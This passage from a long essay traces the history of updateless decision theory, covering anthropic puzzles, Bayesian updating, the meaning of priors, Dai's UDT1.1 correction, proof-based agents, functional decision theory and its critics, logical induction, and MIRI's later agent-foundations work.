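
Dai concluded that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". If you have firm views about what to believe and weak ones about morality, you can adjust your morality to fit, or do the reverse if your moral views are firmer. A third option is to reject the approach because it links the two too closely. Dai had wavered between the first two options. He had argued for discounting the value of individuals by a measure of complexity, much as UDASSA weights moments of experience, but he had also argued that the choice of a prior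 may be more or less arbitrary. A reader warned that the link lets a bad intuition in one area distort the other.

The conversion doesn't remove the difficulties of SIA either. Another reader imagined an endless list of theories, each with a trillion times as many observers as the one before and half its prior probability. SIA then makes each theory more probable than the one before, so it never yields usable probabilities. The summing agent has a similar problem, because a cost of one dollar per person has an infinite expected total. The averaging agent avoids this problem but has to accept that adding any number of equally happy people to the world makes it no better.

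### Is the problem solved or hidden?

Some readers thought Dai had only moved the problem. One wrote that UDT corrects mistakes in the usual theories but "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". A later critic found it ironic that a theory invented to explain anthropic reasoning mostly avoided the subject. He couldn't accept that such questions have no definite answers. He argued that anyone who went through a long series of copying experiments would observe some frequency, and that UDT doesn't predict what it would be. Dai replied that he had said from the start that UDT turns these problems into ethical ones.

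Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, deliberately changed the subject from probabilities to decisions. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) argues that long-run frequencies don't settle what probability Sleeping Beauty should give to heads. If the experiment is repeated many times, the coin lands heads in half of the runs, but only a third of the awakenings follow heads, and the idea of frequency doesn't determine whether to count runs or awakenings. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) does without anthropic probabilities. It uses only what both sides accept: the ordinary chance of the coin, what Beauty wants, and the fact that her copies are identical.

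Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can spend x dollars on a ticket that pays one dollar if the coin landed tails. On tails she wakes twice and buys twice. If she wants the largest total for all her awakenings, buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she wants the best average, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, so she should buy only below 1/2. The two Beauties differ only in what they want for their other selves, although an observer could say that the first believes in tails to degree 2/3 and the second to degree 1/2. Bostrom had made a similar point about clones and bets in 1997.

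A selfish Beauty is harder to handle because two copies who both think "everything to me" want opposite things, even though they state their preferences in the same words. Armstrong distinguishes psychological from physical selfishness, and the two lead to different decisions. When the agents aren't identical, he relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one agent's decision is linked to another's that come true if the agents hold them.

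Armstrong calls ADT the anthropic version of UDT and says it has certain advantages, but he does not claim it is the ideal theory. He also applies it to the Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that extinction is probably near. Under ADT, we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants. A February 2015 update to Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* takes the same approach and calls most of the essay's earlier reasoning partly confused. It recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once and relying on non-anthropic priors.

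This is a good answer for anyone deciding what to do, but the critic wanted to know what he would see, and ADT's only answer to that is that the question is ambiguous.

### When updating is the right thing to do

A decision theory that drops Bayesian updating should explain why updating works almost everywhere. On 16 November 2009 Dai published *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*, which introduced LessWrong to *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002), a paper by the economist Paolo Ghirardato. The paper starts from axioms like those the statistician Leonard Savage used to derive expected utility. An agent satisfies Ghirardato's axioms exactly when it maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Dai observed that one of the axioms fails in counterfactual mugging and in the absent-minded driver's problem, and took this as a reason to look for an alternative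 to updating, such as UDT.

Two properties, dynamic consistency and consequentialism, explain the failure. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency as the requirement that updated preferences respect the choices you planned in advance, and they call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Consequentialism here is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) uses the term to mean that your preferences after learning something don't depend on payoffs you have forgone or on events that didn't happen.

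In most problems an agent can have both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. If you bet on a coin, nothing you do after tails changes what you would have won on heads. In counterfactual mugging, what you do after tails does change it, so no agent can both keep to the best plan and ignore the event that didn't happen. UDT1 pays, so it keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism.

The driver's case breaks the same assumption in another way. "I am at the first intersection" and "I am at the second" can both be true on one trip, at different times, whereas heads and tails exclude each other. Since his choice at one intersection affects the other, he can't judge an action by considering only one intersection.

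In a postscript, Dai noted that an agent in Ghirardato's framework could skip the division step in Bayes' rule and still make the same choices. For example, if two hypotheses each have a prior probability of 1/2, and an observation has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second, multiplying gives 0.4 and 0.1. Bayes' rule then divides both by 0.5 so that they add up to one, which doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. If the agent never divided, its beliefs would all grow weaker over its life. Dai asked why human beliefs don't work like this.

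It was less clear whether an agent should also decline to update on its own calculations. In the September discussion, Dai and Nesov considered a mugging in which Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is 0, and if it is 1, pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid the $100. Dai thought that an agent able to calculate the digit should refuse whenever it gets 0. He reasoned that if the digit is really 1, Omega's simulation of the agent will also calculate a 1 and hand over the money, so the agent will receive the $10,000 and would still keep its $100 if the digit were 0. Nesov answered that Omega simulates what the agent would do if the digit were 0, and an agent with Dai's policy would refuse there and lose the $10,000. They disagreed about what it means to suppose that a false arithmetical statement is true, a question that Dai had left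 to the "mathematical intuition" in UDT1.

### What the weights mean

An agent that never updates uses the same prior in every decision, so the source of that prior matters very much. Dai discussed this on 11 December in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. He treated probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and listed four views of what the weights are, all of which he had considered or held at some point.

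| What is real | What the weight on a world measures | Dai's objections |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | My belief that this world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we were very lucky. We know nothing about how the real one came to be selected. |
| All possible worlds | My belief that I am in this world | Before I observe anything I have no reason to favour any world, yet the weights can't all be equal. |
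| All possible worlds, some more than others | How real this world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what makes them so. |
| All possible worlds | How much I care about this world | What I care about seems arbitrary too, though perhaps values are allowed to be. Or this adds another hard problem to those we already have about values. |

Dai thought the main problem with all four was arbitrariness. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but you can read some information off any particular prior. His example was a universal distribution, in which a universal Turing machine (a computer that can run any program) receives random bits as its program and outputs the history of a world, so worlds with shorter programs get more weight. As in his 2007 objection to UD+ASSA, the problem is the choice of machine. The distribution contains information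 about which machine you used, and Dai asked where that information came from.

Our prior may have come from evolution, which could have built useful information into our genes. Dai answered that we can trust such a prior only to the extent that evolution approximates Bayesian updating. Evolution would then have needed its own prior, which would have had to represent complete ignorance.

Dai leaned towards the view that probabilities measure how much an agent cares about each world, because arbitrary weights are easiest to accept on that view. The view also fits how agents use probabilities, which is always to multiply them by utilities. If you double the weight on one world and halve the utility of everything in it, you make the same choices. For the same reason, the trillion in the presumptuous philosopher problem can be treated either as a factor in the probability or as a number of people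 to care about.

The view also suits the most ambitious example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the multiverse of all mathematical structures. If every world program runs, the weight on a program can't be the chance that it is the real one, but it can still measure how much the agent's preferences depend on what happens there. Dai now suggested that expected utility with Bayesian updating is only an approximation to UDT that works in most situations, and that this reading of probability is attractive even apart from the cases where updating fails.

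### The wishful-thinking prior

One reader was alarmed that, if the weights are a matter of preference, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. He saw no reason to keep preferring simple worlds, since science predicts that the world may well kill him. He could instead adopt a "wishful thinking" prior on which everything turns out as he likes. Dai answered that you don't do this because it isn't your actual prior, just as you don't rewrite your utility function to make everything infinitely good. He said you also care about worlds where things go badly and want to make them better.

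The reader replied that there are infinitely many worlds where he wins without trying, and others where people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they cover in red paint. He asked why he should work on the simple ones. Dai asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone gave him a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, he already cared more about simple worlds. The reader called this a good point and said he would have to think about it.

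It is a good point about people who already behave sensibly, but it doesn't count against somebody who really does care mainly about the worlds where his ticket wins. Dai didn't claim that it did, since he left the choice of weights to moral philosophy. Another reply in the discussion was that people remember that they have tried wishing and it failed. But there are possible worlds where wishing fails until today and works from tomorrow, and you need a prior to dismiss them.

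Matolcsi (2026) takes up the same dispute in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, which names Dai among its influences. He uses Bigfoot to show how a simplicity prior depends on the choice of Turing machine. On some machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program. Defenders of simplicity priors reply that with enough evidence every machine gives the same answer, but Matolcsi has to decide whether to open the door to that room using only the evidence he already has.

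He also shows how a probability can depend on values even when the coin is fair. Each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she chooses one of two bets. The first gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the second gives her a piece if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she is indifferent between them. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is twice as good as eating it once, p is 1/3. If the second time adds nothing, p solves ½p + ½(2p − p²) = ½, which gives about 0.382. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for rain and inflation, but on anthropic questions he refuses to give one until someone specifies the bet or the decision.

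He ends his series with *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, which assumes there is no objective morality. A commenter on that post remarked that someone who treats the weights as measures of how much they care could simply decide that Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance out of random matter, don't matter much. The commenter called wishing them away like this "ad hoc", a complaint close to the one Dai's reader made in 2009.

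Other critics object to putting the prior above experience at all. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* accepts that an agent might honour commitments it would have made early in its existence, after learning the basic facts about its universe. Dai's theory goes further back, to a point before any observation, and the post asks where a theory of agency that outranks all our observations would come from.

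*PSA*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calls the caring view "a bit unmotivated", because what exists and what is probable shouldn't depend entirely on what we want. It also objects to objective simplicity priors, since they seem to imply that people matter more if they are easier to locate in the universe. It proposes adding up everything that happens in all possible worlds, without weights, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. A commenter objected that counting worlds can't replace probabilities even for a biased coin, which has two outcomes with unequal chances. The author replied that the proposal adds up whole universes and leaves the chances inside each one alone. The post acknowledges a more serious difficulty, which is that the total depends on the order in which you add. It suggests that a universal Turing machine might supply the order, but someone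 would have to choose the machine.

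## From February 2010: the correction to UDT and its use in MIRI's research

Dai had usually described UDT1 as finding the best function from inputs to outputs, but his August 2009 rule handles only one input at a time. He had assumed that the best function would somehow result from the individual choices, because UDT1 accounts for the logical links between copies of itself. In February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

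Two copies of an agent receive the inputs 1 and 2, and each chooses A or B without communicating. If they choose different options, each gets $10. If they choose the same one, neither gets anything. There are four policies:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The copy with input 1 has to work out what its own choice implies about the other copy's choice. If choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B, and both options look worthless. If choosing A instead implies that the other copy chooses B, and choosing B implies that it chooses A, then both options look worth $20. In that case the copy is indifferent and might as well choose A. But the copy with input 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, in which case they get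 nothing.

Dai's correction, UDT1.1, chooses the whole policy first. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as follows. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, calculate

EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all E, and M(f,E) is the probability that the world programs run as E describes if the agent implements f. Take the f with the highest total and output f(X). The input X plays no part until this last step, so both copies do the same calculation. Two policies tie at $20, but any fixed tie-break, such as alphabetical order, leads both copies to the same one. Nesov had asked for whole strategies in June 2009, and each copy can now work out the strategy for itself.

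McAllister wasn't convinced that UDT1 needed correcting. UDT1 leaves its "mathematical intuition" unspecified, and he constructed one that wins the game. On input 1, it assigns probability 1 to the copies choosing differently if the output is A, and to both choosing B if the output is B. On input 2, it assigns probability 1 to the copies choosing differently if the output is B, and to both choosing A if the output is A. The first copy therefore returns A and the second returns B. These probabilities are also reasonable, because if the second copy does return B, changing the first copy's output to B would make them match.

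Nesov called this cheating, because you can make an agent do anything, including the worst possible thing, by choosing its mathematical intuition to suit. McAllister then showed that in this game every intuition wins if it is certain, accurate, and right about what would happen if someone altered one copy's output. But two intuitions meet these conditions, one for each winning policy, and something has to select the same one for both copies. Dai replied that nothing in UDT1 treats the two cases differently, so he didn't see why it would assign them different probabilities. McAllister showed that some UDT1 agents succeed, but not how to build one without looking at the game first.

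The correction can leave an agent with too many policies to compare. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 sequence of posts on turning UDT into a usable algorithm, gives a formula for the number of policies. By this formula, an agent with two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps has 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. McAllister pointed out that if inputs can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many mappings, so a brute-force search never finishes.

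### The agent that simulates its predictor

Dai and a few others continued the work on a private mailing list, the decision-theory workshop. In April 2010 Drescher sent the list a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". Vladimir Slepnev (the commenter cousin_it) made it public in May 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*. In this version, the agent can simulate the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power the agent has.

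A UDT agent runs the simulation and learns what the predictor predicted. It then treats the prediction as a fixed fact that does not depend on its own choice. Given a fixed prediction, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning without a simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor could have taken one box and received $1,000,000. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes this as a problem where more computing power appears to hurt the agent.

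UDT1.1 doesn't solve this problem, because it sets aside its input but not the results of its own calculations. Dai had found the same fault in August 2009 in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn, and Drescher distilled the problem from scenarios he credited to Dai and others.

Some readers objected to the set-up. One thought the predictor had an unfair advantage because it could assume that the agent's reasoning was consistent, while both would become inconsistent if each assumed this about the other. Another asked whether the agent could prove that long calculations lead to only $1,000. It could, but it would then have to ignore a result it had already calculated, and the existing versions of the theory had no way to do that. Slepnev's general reply to such objections was that he had taken so long to understand Newcomb's problem because he kept denying its assumptions.

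Slepnev also reported that Dai had a tentative new theory that solved the problem. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai proposed "UDT2" on the list in 2011. Roughly, the agent does a limited amount of calculation and then chooses how to decide, before working out facts that other agents' predictions depend on. The proposal leaves open how much calculation is enough.

### From the mailing list to MIRI's papers

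Slepnev replaced the mathematical intuition with a search for proofs, which a mathematician could study. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the world is a program that calls the agent's program and returns a payoff. The agent has the code of both. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 1,000,000", and returns the output with the highest payoff it has found. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent once to fill the box and once to make the choice, so the agent can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000.

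This defines a sense in which a deterministic program "could" do something else. Slepnev kept Dai's world program and replaced probabilities with proofs. He noted that the method explains only an agent's suppositions about itself, and would "fail miserably" if one agent used it to reason about another.

By 2014 this research was officially part of MIRI's work. Nate Soares's guide for prospective MIRI researchers covered decision theory, and in November MIRI opened a forum for technical work of this kind. In *MIRIxUW workshop, March 21* (2015), Eisenstat invited a local study group to read the forum's recent posts about UDT.

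Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Dai's UDT with two ideas: choosing a policy before updating on observations, and treating a decision as the output of an algorithm that may also run elsewhere. Neither idea was unique to Dai. In 1994 the philosopher David Gauthier had argued for choosing whole policies, and Christopher Meacham proposed a similar procedure in 2010. Soares and Fallenstein say that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn each found the idea about algorithms independently. Soares and Fallenstein added an argument that the designers of a powerful AI need both ideas, and made two attempts to make UDT precise.

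The argument uses a blackmail case in which a researcher can predict an AI perfectly from its source code. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million, and does so only if the AI will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher releases it, whereas an agent that chooses the best policy would refuse, so the researcher does not.

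If the researcher copied the code before the AI could commit itself, a causal agent pays, even if it chooses whole policies, because it regards the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. The AI refuses only if it treats its choice as determining the copy's behaviour as well as its own. This is also why a CDT agent wouldn't simply rewrite itself into a UDT agent. It would change how it deals with future predictions, but it sees no benefit in changing how it responds to predictions based on its old code.

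The first attempt to make UDT precise uses a graph like TDT's, but sets the algorithm's node to whole policies instead of single actions. Nobody knew how to draw the graph from a detailed physical description. The graph would have to show that two machines run the same algorithm even if they were programmed in different languages, and represent an opponent who copies the agent's choice only 80% of the time.

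The second attempt follows Slepnev. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each. In the blackmail case, it starts with the best outcome, losing nothing. It finds a proof that refusing leads to that outcome but none that paying does, so it refuses. The search needs an oracle to determine which proofs exist, so the algorithm defines a good choice but nobody could run it.

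The definition still has problems. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down; otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent will predict any number he writes, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

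Another problem is that, in logic, a false assumption implies anything. Suppose a program always returns "Low", for a payoff of 1, though the payoff would be 2 for "Medium" and 3 for "High". Since one can prove that it never returns "Medium", one can also prove the statement "if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3". The search may therefore select Medium as the best policy. An agent running the search on itself avoids this problem. If it ever proved that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would choose that policy, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is consistent. But this argument applies to one particular algorithm and doesn't explain what a false supposition about a program means.

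### Functional decision theory and its critics

MIRI presented its approach to philosophers under a new name, functional decision theory (FDT). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) tell the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask: "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" They say that FDT earns more than CDT on Newcomb's problem and does better than EDT on the smoking lesion problem. In the latter, a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is harmless, but an agent following EDT treats giving it up as good news about its health.

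Their third example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you are there. Agents who follow CDT or EDT would refuse to pay after arriving, so the driver leaves them behind. Agents who follow FDT would pay, so he takes them to town.

According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, FDT and UDT superseded TDT because TDT refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. FDT therefore took from Dai the updateless answer that Yudkowsky had still been unsure about in August 2009. It kept the causal graph from TDT, which Soares has said Dai doesn't endorse. As Soares remembered it, Dai was holding out for an agent that uses ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does, but with uncertainty about logic as well as about the world.

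Dropping updates removes at least one of the usual objections to making decisions with conditional probabilities. *UDT1.01* gives an example in which your house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000. A perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for $100 if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay. EDT pays when the letter arrives, because paying is then evidence that there are no termites. As a policy, paying costs $199 on average, because the letter comes 99% of the time, while refusing costs $100. An agent that uses conditional probabilities to choose a policy in advance therefore refuses without needing a causal graph.

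Schwarz objects to FDT as a whole. In his version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you must ignore the million you can see if you follow FDT, and consider what would be in the box if FDT recommended something else. That supposition applies to every follower of FDT in history. It is also impossible if FDT doesn't in fact recommend that, so a defender of FDT would have to explain how to calculate probabilities under an impossible supposition. In another of his examples, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have one.

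A defender can reply that someone designing an agent for a world full of predictors should choose the policy that does best across all the situations the agent might face, including those it never will. Soares and Fallenstein argue this way about blackmail. This is a good reply about what to build, but the man in Schwarz's example isn't building anything, and his existence isn't in doubt. The defenders had already conceded most of the point about impossible suppositions, since Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that it wasn't clear that a satisfactory method of reasoning about them exists.

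*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a less strange reason for following the theory's advice. As the hitchhiker, you pay the driver because you are cooperating with your past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. This works well when your past self would have wanted to make the promise. It is harder to apply when the other party copied your code before you could promise anything, since the commitment then belongs to an imaginary earlier self.

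### Logic and other people

Dai had left logical uncertainty as a gap in UDT1. MIRI's main answer was *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, which describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the prices come to reflect patterns in mathematics long before the proofs arrive.

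Logical induction looks like the missing mathematical intuition, but it doesn't complete UDT. A logical inductor updates on each new proof, so an agent that uses the latest probabilities will refuse to pay in the mugging with a digit of pi once it has calculated the digit. The agent can use earlier probabilities instead, but the guarantees concern the long run and the early probabilities may be very poor. Logical induction also doesn't settle what would follow if the agent took an action it is almost certain not to take.

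*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, set out MIRI's research problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Demski and Garrabrant drew on updateless reasoning and considered how to extend it to logic. Dai had assumed that an agent comes with its source code and a tidy input. They dropped the assumption of a clean boundary between agent and world, and treated decision theory as one of four connected problems.

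The other gap concerns agents who want different things. Dai had raised it in August 2009 with his example of the two AI designers, and he stated it more precisely in his discussion with McAllister. Two agents are alike except in their preferences, and each chooses C or D. If they choose the same option, both get nothing. If the first chooses C and the second D, they get 4 and 5 respectively; if they do the reverse, they get 5 and 4. UDT1.1 solved the game with two copies because both copies ranked the policies alike. In this game each agent prefers a different outcome, and Dai saw no principled way to decide between them.

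Declining to update on logic can make such conflicts worse. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If you prove that your opponent won't swerve, you should swerve. But an opponent who expects you to reason this way has a reason to commit early, and so do you. One participant in a later discussion called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The number game has the same structure, and the agent that predicts better gives way there too.

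### Later work and Dai's second thoughts

In a discussion of strategy with MIRI, Dai wrote that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help those who might build a dangerous AI as much as those trying to build a safe one. When MIRI's website later listed him for one of its workshops, a reader asked him why.

In September 2023 he published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He wrote that he had never meant UDT as a finished solution, and listed problems it had exposed. One is that UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of the world, so it can't represent caring about yourself in particular, which people seem to do. Another is that people don't have their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about logical links between their decisions and anyone else's.

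He also returned to the stubborn designer. Suppose 90% of a population follows UDT and 10% follows CDT, nobody can tell them apart, and random pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The UDT agents cooperate, because if they all defected they would get 1 each. They average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the CDT agents average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT agents do as well as they can given who they are, but each would rather have been one of the few defectors.

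*UDT1.01* attributes the slow progress to the range of worlds that researchers wanted the theory to handle. For any policy, one can invent a world that rewards that policy and punishes every other. No search can do well in all such worlds, and a prior that favours some of them already contains a great deal of unexplained information. The paper therefore proposes restricting the theory to worlds with a structure that an agent can learn, including how well others predict the agent. This is a more practical form of the question Dai asked in December 2009 about where a prior gets its information.

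The same author remarks that updateless problems arise naturally when an agent plans for the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents a learning agent that plans this way. At each step, the agent calculates how each policy on a limited list would do in the worst environment it still considers possible, and acts on the best one. The environment may depend on the policy, as in Newcomb's problem. Unlike UDT1.1, the agent updates its beliefs after every observation and then chooses a policy again.

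MIRI no longer leads this work. In June 2024 it announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, whose members would continue independently, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. Dai still considers the subject unfinished. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, from November 2025, lists decision theory in general and UDT in particular among the problems he had spent years trying to make clear to others.
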